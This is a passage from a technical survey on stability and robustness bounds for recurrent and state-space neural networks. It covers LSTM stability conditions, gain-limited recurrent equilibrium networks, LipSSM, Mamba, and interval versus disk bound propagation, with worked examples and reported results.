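q_t ≤ ō·p_t + s·q_{t−1} + ¼·tanh(c̄)·‖Θ_o‖·d_t, with s = ¼·tanh(c̄)·‖U_o‖

Inserting the first inequality into the second leaves a recursion for the pair (p, q), whose matrix is

A = [[f̄, α], [ō·f̄, ō·α + s]]

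If its spectral radius is below 1, the LSTM is incrementally stable. Terzi and colleagues turn this into two inequalities on the weights:

f̄ + ō·α + s < 1 + f̄·s and f̄·s < 1

The first can be rearranged as

ō·α < (1 − f̄)(1 − s)

The left side cannot be negative and f̄ is below 1, so s must also be below 1. The second inequality therefore follows from the first. The rearranged form also shows that longer memory limits feedback through the hidden state, since the permitted feedback α falls towards zero as f̄ approaches 1.

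Using two numbers instead of one gives a faster rate of decay. With Miller and Hardt's limits, the matrix has a spectral radius of about 0.94, so differences eventually fade by about 6 per cent per step instead of 0.3 per cent.

#### One network that passes and two that fail

Take an LSTM with two units and one input between −1 and 1. For all four gates, the input weight of each unit is 0.5 and U = [[0.2, 0.1], [0.1, 0.2]], whose largest singular value is 0.3. All offsets are zero except the forget gate's, which varies:

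| Forget-gate offset | f̄ | c̄ | ō·α | (1 − f̄)(1 − s) | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.48 | 0.254 | 0.289 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.70 | 0.265 | 0.250 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 3.23 | 0.344 | 0.131 | 1.22 |

Only the first network passes. A higher offset raises f̄, which shrinks the right side and also raises α, because the cell state can grow larger.

The limit is weak even for the network that passes. Solving the recursion for its long-run value shows that a change of up to d in every input moves the hidden state by at most 18.3·d. For constant inputs, the true factor never exceeds about 0.9. With d = 0.1 the limit is 1.83, which adds no information because the gate limits alone keep any two hidden states within 1.76 of each other.

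### From a condition to a penalty

Terzi and colleagues add the inequalities to the training loss. Write r for the left side of an inequality minus its right side, so that r is negative when the inequality holds. The loss charges 0.004 per unit of r above zero and gives a reward of only 0.00002 per unit below zero, so training has little reason to sacrifice accuracy for extra stability. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward violations, presumably a misprint.)

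The model of the pH reactor was a seven-unit LSTM trained on 15 simulated experiments of 2,000 samples each. On a separate test experiment, its error was 3.5 per cent of the output's variation around its mean. The spectral radius was 0.95, so a difference between two runs falls to about 1 per cent of its initial size in 90 steps, or 15 minutes of reactor time.

The recurrent weight matrices of all three gates had norms of 0.01, compared with 0.4 for the candidate update. The gates therefore responded almost entirely to the input rather than the hidden state. The penalty may have caused this, but Terzi and colleagues report no network trained without it.

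### The maximum-norm version

De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, measure states by their largest coordinate. Their condition for each layer is

f̄ + ī·‖U_g‖∞ < 1

where ‖U_g‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values. It guarantees plain input-to-state stability, not the incremental kind, so the unit that one input switches permanently passes this test too.

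De Carli and colleagues point out that the output gate no longer appears, which leaves fewer parameters in the penalty, but this also makes the condition stricter. They require the largest row sum of a two-by-two matrix to be below 1. A spectral radius below 1 would also be enough in the maximum norm, and it would bring back the factor ō. With f̄ = 0.82, ī = 0.51, ō = 0.61 and a row sum of 0.4, the version with ō gives 0.94 and the version without it gives 1.02.

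The training loss is

(mean squared error) + 0.05 · Σ max(f̄ + ī·‖U_g‖∞ − 1 + 0.05, 0)

with one term for each layer. The second 0.05 is a safety margin: the penalty disappears only when a layer's sum is 0.95 or less. A layer at 1.10 adds 0.05 · 0.15 = 0.0075 to the loss.

A penalty alone does not guarantee stability, so De Carli and colleagues also changed the stopping rule. Every 25 iterations, the program measures the error on validation data and saves the weights only if this error has improved and every layer satisfies the condition. Training ends after more than 20 checks without improvement or after 2,500 iterations, and the program returns the best saved weights. Any network it returns is therefore provably input-to-state stable.

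The data come from an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. The network predicts 12 temperatures from seven inputs, including heater settings, fan speed and the presence of bottles. The 12 experiments lasted 2 to 7.5 hours each, with a sample every 30 seconds. Nine were used for training, two for validation and one for testing.

The penalised three-layer LSTM had the highest median accuracy across the 12 temperatures, slightly ahead of a penalised GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler variant of the LSTM). Both did better than the same networks trained without the penalty, which failed the stability conditions. A physics-based model with 74 parameters had the lowest median accuracy.

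De Carli and colleagues suggest that promoting stability helps the network generalise. However, their comparison gives the penalty an advantage, because they tuned the layer sizes and learning rate for penalised training and then reused them for the ordinary networks. The test also covers only one experiment, and its 12 temperatures are not independent results because they come from the same oven.

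### Recovery after a disturbance

Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, relax the incremental condition by recalculating the state bounds repeatedly. A hidden value is at most ō·tanh(c̄), which is smaller than the limit of 1 used in the original calculation. Recalculating the gate bounds with this smaller limit lowers f̄, ī, ḡ and ō, which in turn lowers c̄ and the limit on hidden values. Each round gives valid bounds as long as the LSTM's starting state lies within them, as the usual starting state of zero always does.

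In the two-unit example with an offset of 0.2, the first round lowers the limit on hidden values from 1 to 0.65 and the spectral radius from 1.02 to 0.96, so the network now passes. With an offset of 1, the radius levels off at 1.16 and the network still fails.

Yoshihara and colleagues tested 20 one-unit LSTMs with random weights. Twenty rounds lowered the spectral radius by 32 per cent on average, and all 20 networks then met the condition.

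They also derive a limit on recovery time. Suppose two runs receive different inputs for a while and then identical inputs. The recovery time is the number of steps until their outputs agree to within a chosen tolerance and stay that close. The state bounds limit how far apart the two runs can be when the disturbance ends, and the spectral radius then limits how slowly the gap closes. If the bound on the output difference starts at 4 and shrinks by the spectral radius at each step, it falls below 0.01 after 117 steps for a radius of 0.95 and after 9 steps for a radius of 0.5. The limit depends only on the weights and covers every disturbance within the permitted input range.

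For training, they penalise

max(spectral radius − 1 + ε, 0)

where a larger ε demands faster recovery. They tried this on a 22-unit LSTM that predicts the water levels in two connected tanks. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 tended to shorten recovery and increase the prediction error. Repeating the state bounds helped much less here than it had for the random networks.

Another experiment, with ε = 0.05, compared the penalty with training on data containing random pulses. The disturbances raised both water-level readings by 1 or 9 for about ten steps. Recovery times are in the paper's own units.

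| Training | Error on test data | Recovery time, disturbance of 9 | Largest deviation, disturbance of 1 | Largest deviation, disturbance of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.007 | 24.4 | 0.03 | 1.23 |
| with pulses of up to 10 | 0.012 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 5.88 |
| with stability penalty | 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 2.80 |

The penalised network recovered about 24 times as fast as the ordinary one, but the disturbance initially moved its output more than twice as far. The spectral radius controls how long a change lasts, while the initial size of the change depends on the input weights in β and Θ_o. A classifier that predicts from the last hidden state would have no time to recover from a substitution in the final words. Yoshihara and colleagues leave a limit on the size of the deviation to future work.

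### Several layers

*Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues, 2023) shows that a stack of LSTM layers is incrementally stable if each layer meets the condition of Terzi and colleagues. Hidden values lie between −1 and 1, so each layer gives the next one a bounded input. Differences pass only upwards through the stack, so the combined matrix is block-triangular and its eigenvalues are those of the individual layers' matrices. The limits on the size of a change still multiply, so two layers that can each enlarge a lasting change tenfold could together enlarge it a hundredfold.

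They trained an LSTM with two layers of eight units on measurements from an electronically controlled brake. The network met the condition and reached a fit of 88.6 per cent, whereas a linear model predicted impossible negative pressures. They did not report results for an LSTM trained without the penalty.

Schimperna and Magni (2023), in *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, use the same matrix to calculate the safety margin a controller needs to keep a plant's outputs within limits. Their formula for α contains a misprint: it has the candidate's weights in place of the input gate's weights U_i. Under the misprinted formula, the unit that one input switches permanently would wrongly count as incrementally stable.

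### Stable networks that fail the test

All these conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary. A one-unit LSTM whose gates are always 0.5 and whose candidate update is tanh(−4h + v) is a counterexample. After the first step, the hidden value is always 0.5·tanh(c), so the new cell value depends only on the old one and the input. Its derivative with respect to the old cell value lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the difference between two cell values given the same input at least halves at every step. Yet the two-by-two matrix has a spectral radius of 1.5. Changing −4 to +4 gives the same matrix, because the norm ‖U_g‖ does not depend on the sign, but that network has two separate resting states when v is 0 and is unstable.

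*An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, 2022) gives a condition for simpler recurrent networks that keeps the signs and lets the coordinates have different weights. The condition holds for a tanh network with W = [[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]], which Miller and Hardt's projection would alter. Weighting the second coordinate ten times as heavily as the first lowers the largest singular value from 5.05 to 0.81. The condition does not apply to LSTMs, because it assumes a weighted sum followed by fixed functions, with no gates that multiply the state.

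The gate limits are another source of looseness. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes the conservatism of similar conditions for GRUs to worst-case norms and global Lipschitz constants. In the two-tank experiment, the ordinary LSTM recovered from every disturbance tested, yet its matrix had a spectral radius of about 150 billion. Values this large can arise because f̄ is computed from a sum of absolute weights. If that sum reaches 25, f̄ is within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1, and the limit on the cell state, which is proportional to 1/(1 − f̄), becomes very large.

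The condition would be harder to meet for text classifiers. With word vectors of 300 coordinates of up to 0.5, 64 hidden units and weights of 0.1 throughout, the sum is 21.4. An ordinary text LSTM would therefore almost certainly fail, and a penalty would have to shrink the weights drastically for the condition to hold.

None of these experiments used text. The modelled plants had one to seven inputs, and their current behaviour depended little on the distant past. Yoshihara and colleagues expect the network to be less accurate and the recovery limit less precise on tasks that need long memory.

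## Recurrent networks built to a prescribed gain

The stability penalties for LSTMs control how quickly a disturbance fades, but not how large it grows before fading. The sequence gain covers both, because it adds up the output changes over the whole run. Several groups now build recurrent networks whose gain cannot exceed a limit γ that the designer chooses before training.

### Adding up the changes

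Run a network twice from the same starting state, with inputs that differ by δ_t at step t, and write Δy_t for the difference between the two outputs. The network has a gain of at most γ if

|Δy_1|² + … + |Δy_T|² ≤ γ²(|δ_1|² + … + |δ_T|²)

for every pair of input sequences and every length T, where |·| is the Euclidean length. If one joins all the inputs into one long vector and all the outputs into another, the gain is the Lipschitz constant of the map between them.

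In a single unit with the rule h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + v_t and the output y_t = h_t, changing one input by 1 changes the outputs by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The squares of these changes add up to 4/3, so the ratio of output change to input change is √(4/3) ≈ 1.15. Changing every input by 1 gives a larger ratio. The change in each successive output gets closer to 2, so the ratio also approaches 2 as the sequence gets longer.

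To prove that no other change does worse, one can use a storage function, as Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021) explain in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*. This function V measures the difference between the two states, somewhat like stored energy. It is never negative, it is zero when the states agree, and at every step it must satisfy

(new V) − (old V) ≤ γ²|δ_t|² − |Δy_t|²

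Summing these inequalities over all steps cancels every V except the first and the last. The first is zero when the starting states are equal, and the last cannot be negative, so the gain inequality follows. If the starting states differ, the first V is added once to the right-hand side.

For the single unit, V = (Δh)² works. Write x for the old state difference, so that the new one is 0.5x + δ, which is also the output difference. With γ = 2 the condition is

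(0.5x + δ)² − x² ≤ 4δ² − (0.5x + δ)²

Moving every term to the right-hand side gives 0 ≤ 0.5x² − 2xδ + 2δ² = 0.5(x − 2δ)², which always holds. In matrix form, the condition is that [[0.5, −1], [−1, 2]] has no negative eigenvalue, and its eigenvalues are 0 and 2.5.

With several units, V becomes ΔhᵀPΔh for some positive definite matrix P, and the condition becomes a matrix inequality in P and the weights. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) quotes the standard result that, for linear systems, a suitable P exists exactly when the system has the required gain. For h_t = a·h_{t−1} + v_t with a between 0 and 1, the smallest provable γ is 1/(1 − a), which is the accumulation that the growth bound penalty on S4 largely leaves out.

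A gain limit of γ also bounds the change in the last output, which is the one a text classifier uses. This change, |Δy_T|, is at most γ times the Euclidean length of the whole input change. The bound is reasonable if an attacker changes a few words, but loose if every word can change. With γ = 2 and 512 words that each change by 0.1, the bound is 2 · 0.1 · √512 ≈ 4.5, although the output of the single unit cannot change by more than 0.2.

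### From matrix inequalities to free parameters

A nonlinear network needs one more ingredient. If an activation function has slopes between 0 and 1, a change Δz in its input and the resulting change Δw in its output satisfy

Δw(Δz − Δw) ≥ 0

Adding a positive multiple of this expression to the left side of the storage condition gives a stricter condition that implies the original. The new condition no longer contains the activation function, so a single matrix inequality can cover tanh, ReLU and the logistic function.

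Enforcing the inequality during training is difficult because P multiplies the weights. Even the set of stable linear systems is not convex. Manchester and colleagues give the example of [[0.5, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0.5]], which both have a spectral radius of 0.5, but their average has a spectral radius of 1.25 and is therefore unstable.

*A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) removed this obstacle by rewriting the network with extra matrices, so that the average of any two admissible networks is admissible. The network still had to satisfy the inequality after every update, so the program added a barrier to the loss that rises to infinity as the network approaches the edge of the admissible set, and shortened any step that would have crossed the edge. A pass through the data took 37.6 seconds, compared with 18.7 for an LSTM,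 and the networks had only ten state coordinates.

A year later the same researchers found a way to avoid the constraint altogether. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, build the matrix that must be positive definite as

H = XᵀX + εI

where X is any matrix and ε is a small positive number. For any nonzero vector z, zᵀHz = |Xz|² + ε|z|² is positive, so H meets the requirement whatever X contains. The program then reads the network's weights off the blocks of H.

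The simplest case is a linear unit, for which Manchester and colleagues' version of the formula reduces to

a = −2H_12/(H_11 + H_22)

If X = [[1, −2], [0, 1]] and ε is negligible, then H = [[1, −2], [−2, 5]] and a = 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The unit is stable for every X, because |H_12| is smaller than the average of H_11 and H_22 in any positive definite matrix. To impose a gain limit as well, the program adds terms to H that depend on γ and on the input and output weights. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust X without a barrier, projection or penalty.

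The recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, has a linear state update and a layer of nonlinear units w_t:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B_1 w_t + B_2 v_t + b_h

w_t = σ(D_11 w_t + C_1 h_{t−1} + D_12 v_t + b_w)

The output is another weighted sum of h_{t−1}, w_t and v_t, and σ here is any activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. Since w_t appears on both sides of the second equation, the program has to find values of w_t that stay the same when put through the equation, hence the word "equilibrium". Some units can therefore feed others within the same time step, which lets one layer act like a deep network. In the acyclic version, each unit receives signals only from units earlier in a fixed order, so the program can calculate them one after another.

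### What a tighter limit costs

Revay and colleagues tested RENs on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet. A shaker on the wing supplied the input, and the network had to predict the readings of three accelerometers. After training, a gradient search looked for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. These are the results for acyclic RENs, with the error given relative to the size of the measured output:

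| Prescribed limit γ | Largest gain found | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The true gain lies between the values in the first two columns. At the tighter limits these values are close, so the proven bound is only slightly above the true gain, and the network is nearly as sensitive as the limit allows. Lowering the limit from 100 to 40 reduces accuracy by three points, and lowering it further to 10 reduces accuracy by another ten. This system responds strongly to its input, and a network with a small gain cannot reproduce that response.

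An unconstrained plain recurrent network reached a gain of 980, and an unconstrained LSTM reached 290. Neither predicted better than the REN with a loose limit, so much of their sensitivity was unnecessary for the task. In the 2020 experiments, on a simulated chain of masses and springs, the constrained networks also lost accuracy more slowly when the test inputs were larger or smaller than those in training.

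### R2DN: removing the equilibrium

Solving for w_t at every step is slow. Even the acyclic version is poorly suited to graphics processors, because it calculates units one after another, while graphics processors are fast at calculating many at once. In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) set D_11 to zero, so w_t no longer has to be solved for, and replace the layer of single activations with an ordinary deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. They build the linear part so that its gain from w_t to the deep network's input is below 1. A difference therefore shrinks each time it passes round the loop between the two parts.

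This table gives the average time for one step, or for one whole image in the last two rows:

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibrations | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22 times |
| estimating the state of a chemical reaction model | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30 times |
| feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 46 times |
| handwritten digits, pixel by pixel | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27 times |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, pixel by pixel | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 15 times |

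R2DN was slightly less accurate than the REN on the F-16 data and CIFAR-10, but better at estimating the reaction's state. Its running time also rose much more slowly than the REN's as Barbara and colleagues enlarged the nonlinear part to fit a test function more closely. The number of parameters in R2DN's linear part still grows with the square of the state's size, and the researchers suggest using simpler matrices to reduce it.

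All these experiments used contracting networks with no prescribed gain. Barbara and colleagues also derive a gain-limited version, but it omits the direct linear path from input to output, which they warn may make it less flexible when the limit is tight. Nobody has yet measured how a tight limit affects an R2DN's performance.

### Stacks of state-space layers

A state-space layer takes even less time to run, because its state update is linear and a program can process all the steps of a sequence in parallel. Massai and colleagues stack such layers, follow each with a nonlinear function with a known Lipschitz constant ζ, and add each layer's input to its output. Their formulas turn free parameters into linear layers with a prescribed gain. One formula can produce almost every linear layer that meets the gain limit and has the same number of inputs, states and outputs, but the computation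 it needs grows with the cube of that number.

Like plain input-to-state stability, the bound describes a single run, not the difference between two runs. In this architecture it also holds for differences, because the linear layers and the Lipschitz functions limit the difference between two signals by the same factors as they limit a single signal.

In *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) use a version that needs less computation to control machines. If a machine has a gain of at most γ_m and its controller a gain of at most γ, the two together are stable whenever γ·γ_m < 1. A designer who fixes γ below 1/γ_m can therefore train the controller for any goal without risking instability. In their example, they steer a formation of wheeled robots past obstacles and each other.

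As in a stack of LSTM layers, the limits multiply. Suppose each layer applies a linear map with gain 1, then a function with ζ = 1, and adds the result to the layer's input. Each layer can at most double a difference, so the limit for four layers is 16, even if the stack amplifies far less.

*LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) avoids multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. Suppose one layer multiplies its two coordinates by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged. The product is too large because both constants use the Euclidean length of the signal z between the layers. If the squared length of z is instead defined as z_1²/4 + 4z_2², neither layer enlarges the signal, and the combined bound is 1, which is exact.

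In LipSSM, each layer learns such a measure for its output, as a matrix Q, and the next layer uses it as the measure for its input. Only the measures at the network's input and output stay fixed, and they set the overall gain. Yoshino and colleagues take this idea from LipKernel, a method for convolutional networks, which have no lasting state.

Inside each layer, the storage condition takes a simple form. After rescaling by the measures, one matrix M turns the old state and the input into the new state and the output (before the activation function). If M enlarges no vector, then

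|new state|² + |output|² ≤ |old state|² + |input|²

which is the storage inequality with V = |Δh|², because a linear layer treats differences as it treats signals. The single unit with a = 0.5 and γ = 2 fits this pattern. With the input measured as 2v, its matrix is M = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], whose largest singular value is exactly 1.

To keep that singular value at or below 1, LipSSM uses a generalised Cayley transform:

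M = (I + K + Y)^{-1}(I − K − Y)

Here K is skew-symmetric and Y is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and free parameters can produce any such pair. When M is a single number, K is zero and M = (1 − Y)/(1 + Y), which lies between −1 and 1 for every Y ≥ 0. In general, any vector x equals (I + K + Y)u for some u. Because uᵀKu is always zero, the K term vanishes and |x|² − |Mx|² = 4uᵀYu, which cannot be negative.

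Yoshino and colleagues tested the guarantee by setting the limit to 1 and searching for the parameters and inputs that gave the largest gain. For networks with one to eight layers, the largest gains found were between 0.996 and 1.000, so the limit held and some networks of this design come very close to it. But a stack of layers that each have a limit of 1 can also reach a gain of 1, for example by copying its input, so this test does not show the benefit of passing measures between layers. No experiment compares LipSSM with a state-space stack whose overall limit is the product of its layers' limits.

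### Why accumulation needs a large gain

Yoshino and colleagues then trained LipSSM to imitate a simple system with a memory parameter α:

x_t = αx_{t−1} + v_t, y_t = tanh(x_t)

For small inputs tanh hardly changes its argument, so the system's gain approaches 1/(1 − α) over a long sequence. They set the limit to 10 throughout, enough for the largest α they tested. The table compares LipSSM with the best of three LipKernel networks:

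| α | Gain needed | LipSSM error | Best LipKernel error | LipSSM gain found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0006 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0031 | 0.43 | 6.0 |

LipSSM won easily, but its training took about 100 minutes and LipKernel's about 10. It was also roughly ten times slower to run.

The comparison is weaker evidence about memory than it seems. At α = 0.1, an input five steps back has almost no influence, so even the smallest convolutional network received every input that mattered, yet the best one still had an error of 0.13. At α = 0.9, the best one received 13 inputs, and older inputs account for only about 6 per cent of the variance of x_t. Most of its error must therefore have a cause other than limited memory, such as its parameterisation or its training.

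At α = 0.9, a small lasting rise in the input eventually raises the system's output by ten times as much. A network with a gain limit of 2 can reproduce at most a fifth of that response, however long it trains. The trained network needed a gain of only 6.0 at α = 0.9, probably because its training inputs were random and seldom pushed the system in one direction for long.

A network can remember an input without having a large gain. A network that repeats each input 100 steps late has a gain of exactly 1, though it needs enough state to store all 100 values. The gain has to grow when a network adds up its inputs over a long period, as a classifier might when it collects evidence of a reviewer's opinion from every sentence. Under a fixed limit on the gain, such a network can still have a long memory, but each input must have less effect on the output. In the linear unit with α = 0.99 and a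 limit of 1, a single input can move the output by at most 0.01.

### Bounding a network that is already trained

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, calculate a bound for an existing plain recurrent network. Their method, RNN-SDP, writes out all N steps as one deep network and uses the same inequality for the activation functions as the REN. An optimiser then finds the smallest L for which the resulting matrix inequality proves

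|Δy_N| ≤ L·√(|δ_1|² + … + |δ_N|² + |Δh_0|²)

This bounds the last output only, and it counts an error Δh_0 in the starting state as one more input change.

They prefer the last output because they believe the sequence gain can understate sensitivity. In their example, two inputs change by 4 and 3, and the outputs change by 5 and 0. The ratio over the whole sequence is 1, but the first output changes by 1.25 times the change in the first input. This is a fair warning about judging a network from one pair of runs, but it does not apply to the gain, which is the largest ratio over all pairs, including the pair in which only the first input changes. The gain is therefore never smaller than the constant for a single output.

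The gain of a recurrent network can be much larger than the Lipschitz constant of its last output alone, which is a good reason to bound the last output in a classifier. For h_t = 0.9h_{t−1} + v_t, the gain is 10, but the constant for the last output is 1/√(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.3. A certificate based on the smaller number covers input changes more than four times as large as one based on the gain.

The test used 100 networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks. A penalty had pushed the largest singular value of each recurrent matrix below 1, as in Miller and Hardt's condition. For sequences of one step, the bound was less than 1 per cent above the largest ratio that a gradient search found. The gap widened with sequence length and settled at about 30 per cent. Trying ten million random pairs instead of searching gave much lower ratios, especially for long sequences, and would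 have made the networks look safer than they are. Restricting the inputs to their normal range tightened the bound by only 1.1 per cent on average.

The bound fell with sequence length and levelled off within about ten steps, because the starting state matters most at first. The unit h_t = 0.8h_{t−1} + 0.2v_t behaves in the same way. Its constant is √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.82 after one step, nearly all of it due to the starting state, and 0.33 in the long run.

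Hamelbeck and Schiffer object that earlier methods ignore the effect of the starting states. The storage function accounts for this effect with a one-off term, but prescribing γ does not limit the size of that term. A controller that restarts its network from an estimated state every few seconds may therefore have larger errors than expected from its gain.

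## State-space models and bounds for inputs of any length

The gain limits of LipSSM and similar designs apply to state-space layers whose matrices are the same for every input. Mamba layers are selective, meaning they compute some of their coefficients from the input. Changing a word therefore changes both what enters the state and how much of the old state is kept, and a bound for fixed coefficients does not account for the second effect.

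### When the input sets the coefficients

Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar (2026), in *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control*, write out Mamba's equations in full. The layer contains many scalar states, each with the update

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t, with a_t = e^{−λΔ_t}

Here x_t is one channel of the input and λ is a fixed positive number. The timescale Δ_t and the coefficient B_t depend on the most recent inputs. Δ_t is the softplus function ln(1 + e^z), where z is a weighted sum plus an offset, so Δ_t is always positive. A large Δ_t makes a_t small, so the state retains little of its past.

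Write u_t for the input term Δ_t B_t x_t, and mark the altered run with a prime. The two states differ by

h_t − h′_t = a_t(h_{t−1} − h′_{t−1}) + (a_t − a′_t)h′_{t−1} + (u_t − u′_t)

A layer with fixed coefficients has no middle term. In a layer whose coefficients depend on the input, if both runs have reached a state of 10 and a changed word lowers a_t from 0.9 to 0.8, the new states differ by 1 even when the input terms are equal.

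Some earlier stability results do not bound how far an altered word can move the state by changing the coefficients. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) shows that small differences between states do not grow exponentially, but it holds the coefficients at their original values. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (Zubić and Scaramuzza, 2025) proves input-to-state stability for coefficients that follow a schedule set from outside.

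A Lipschitz constant for the whole network is also hard to obtain, because Mamba multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The function x is Lipschitz, but x · x is not, because its slope grows without limit. Cevaal and colleagues point out that the factors must also be bounded. If two functions have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g and absolute values of at most M_f and M_g, their product has the Lipschitz constant M_f L_g + M_g L_f. This constant is valid only for inputs where the bounds M_f and M_g hold.

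### Boxes that stay exact and boxes that diverge

In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar study when intervals remain useful on very long inputs. Interval propagation can lose precision when it computes the ranges of a_t and u_t from the words, and again when it carries the state's interval from one step to the next. They prove that carrying the interval forward loses no precision for layers like Mamba, where each state has its own nonnegative factor a_t.

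For example, suppose a state can take any value in [2, 3], with a_t in [0.5, 0.6] and u_t in [0, 1]. The new state is at most 0.6 · 3 + 1 = 2.8 and at least 0.5 · 2 + 0 = 1. Both limits are attainable, so the interval [1, 2.8] is exact, and the intervals remain exact after any number of steps. This exactness assumes that a_t and u_t can take their extreme values independently, although both depend on the same words.

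The argument fails if the transition mixes several states with different signs. Take the matrix

A = [[0.64, −0.64], [0.64, 0.64]]

which turns a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.9. In ten steps, every state shrinks to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of its length. The matrix of absolute entries has 0.64 everywhere, and its spectral radius is 1.27. The next table starts with two states that differ by up to 1 in each coordinate and receive the same inputs.

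| After step | Largest true difference in either coordinate | Limit from the absolute entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 125 |

The limit is exact after one step. The square of possible differences then stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. The calculation for the next step rotates this whole box instead of the square inside it, so the excess compounds. Interval analysts call this the wrapping effect.

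The example shows a weakness of every component-wise bound that advances one step at a time in fixed coordinates. A growth bound matrix for this state transition must have entries of at least 0.64, so the bound can grow by 27 per cent per step even though no entry overstates a derivative. Computing the derivatives more accurately can't reduce this growth, and neither can weighting the coordinates differently, because that leaves the matrix's spectral radius unchanged.

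Keeping the signs for longer, by taking absolute values only every second step, gives a bound that shrinks. This works because A² turns the state by 90 degrees, and the matrix of its absolute entries has a spectral radius of 0.81. Measuring Euclidean length also works here, because the largest singular value of A is 0.9. For the earlier matrix [[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]], by contrast, the component-wise bound levels off but the Euclidean one does not.

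### Disks for complex states

Many linear state-space layers have complex states. Each is a pair of real coordinates that a complex factor λ turns by an angle θ and scales by |λ|. The limits from absolute entries grow if

|λ| · (|cos θ| + |sin θ|) > 1

For |λ| = 0.99, a rotation of 0.6 degrees is enough to make the boxes diverge. Layers with long memories have |λ| close to 1, so nearly any rotation has this effect on them.

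Xie and Alanwar therefore enclose each complex state in a disk. Rotating a disk does not change its radius, so each step multiplies the radius by |λ| and adds the effect of the new input. In the 45-degree example, a disk around the starting square shrinks from a radius of 1.41 to 0.49 in ten steps.

The disk still includes states that no input can reach. A real input with a given range can move the complex state only along a line segment, which the method replaces with a disk whose diameter is that segment. In a direction at an angle φ to the segment, the true reach is |cos φ| times the disk's radius. The average of |cos φ| over all directions is 2/π, so in at least one direction the combined reach of all inputs is at least 2/π times the radius of the combined disk. That radius is therefore at most π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the distance from the combined disk's centre to the farthest reachable state,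 however long the sequence is.

This guarantee does not extend to every output. If the inputs move only the imaginary part of the state and the output reads only the real part, the true effect is zero, but the disk gives a positive bound. The guarantee also requires λ to be independent of the input. For selective layers with complex states, Xie and Alanwar show that no constant factor holds.

They compared boxes and disks on two trained networks with complex states, using IMDB reviews and changes of up to 10⁻⁸ in every coordinate of every word vector. They measured looseness as the computed loss of margin divided by a first-order estimate of the largest true loss. With boxes, the looseness was about 10⁶⁵ even with no text before the review, and with 1,024 extra words the limits exceeded the computer's number range for almost every review. With disks, it stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every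 length. The disk limits are still very loose, but most of that looseness arises in other parts of the network.

Trained LSTMs and GRUs show a similar mismatch between the true Jacobians and the matrices that interval arithmetic effectively uses. For the median review, the true Jacobians shrank differences, while the interval matrices enlarged them by 17 to 132 per cent per word. Interval propagation could not certify any review against even a tiny change to one word 128 or more positions before the end. For Mamba, the certified change to a single word was about 10 to 18 times larger 1,024 words from the end than one word from it, because distant words have less influence.

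### A contraction penalty for linear classifiers

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, uses boxes for a linear classifier with fixed matrices. When each coordinate of each word vector changes by at most δ and the largest row sum ‖A‖∞ is below 1, the maximum-norm recursion from the first section limits the change in each state coordinate to

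δ‖B‖∞ / (1 − ‖A‖∞)

Training adds a multiple of max(‖A‖∞ − 1, 0) to the loss.

The test used a classifier with eight state coordinates, trained on 10,000 online comments to recognise toxic ones. With the penalty, the row sum was 0.999, and without it 1.091. These are the shares of correctly classified test comments with a certificate:

| δ | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
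| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

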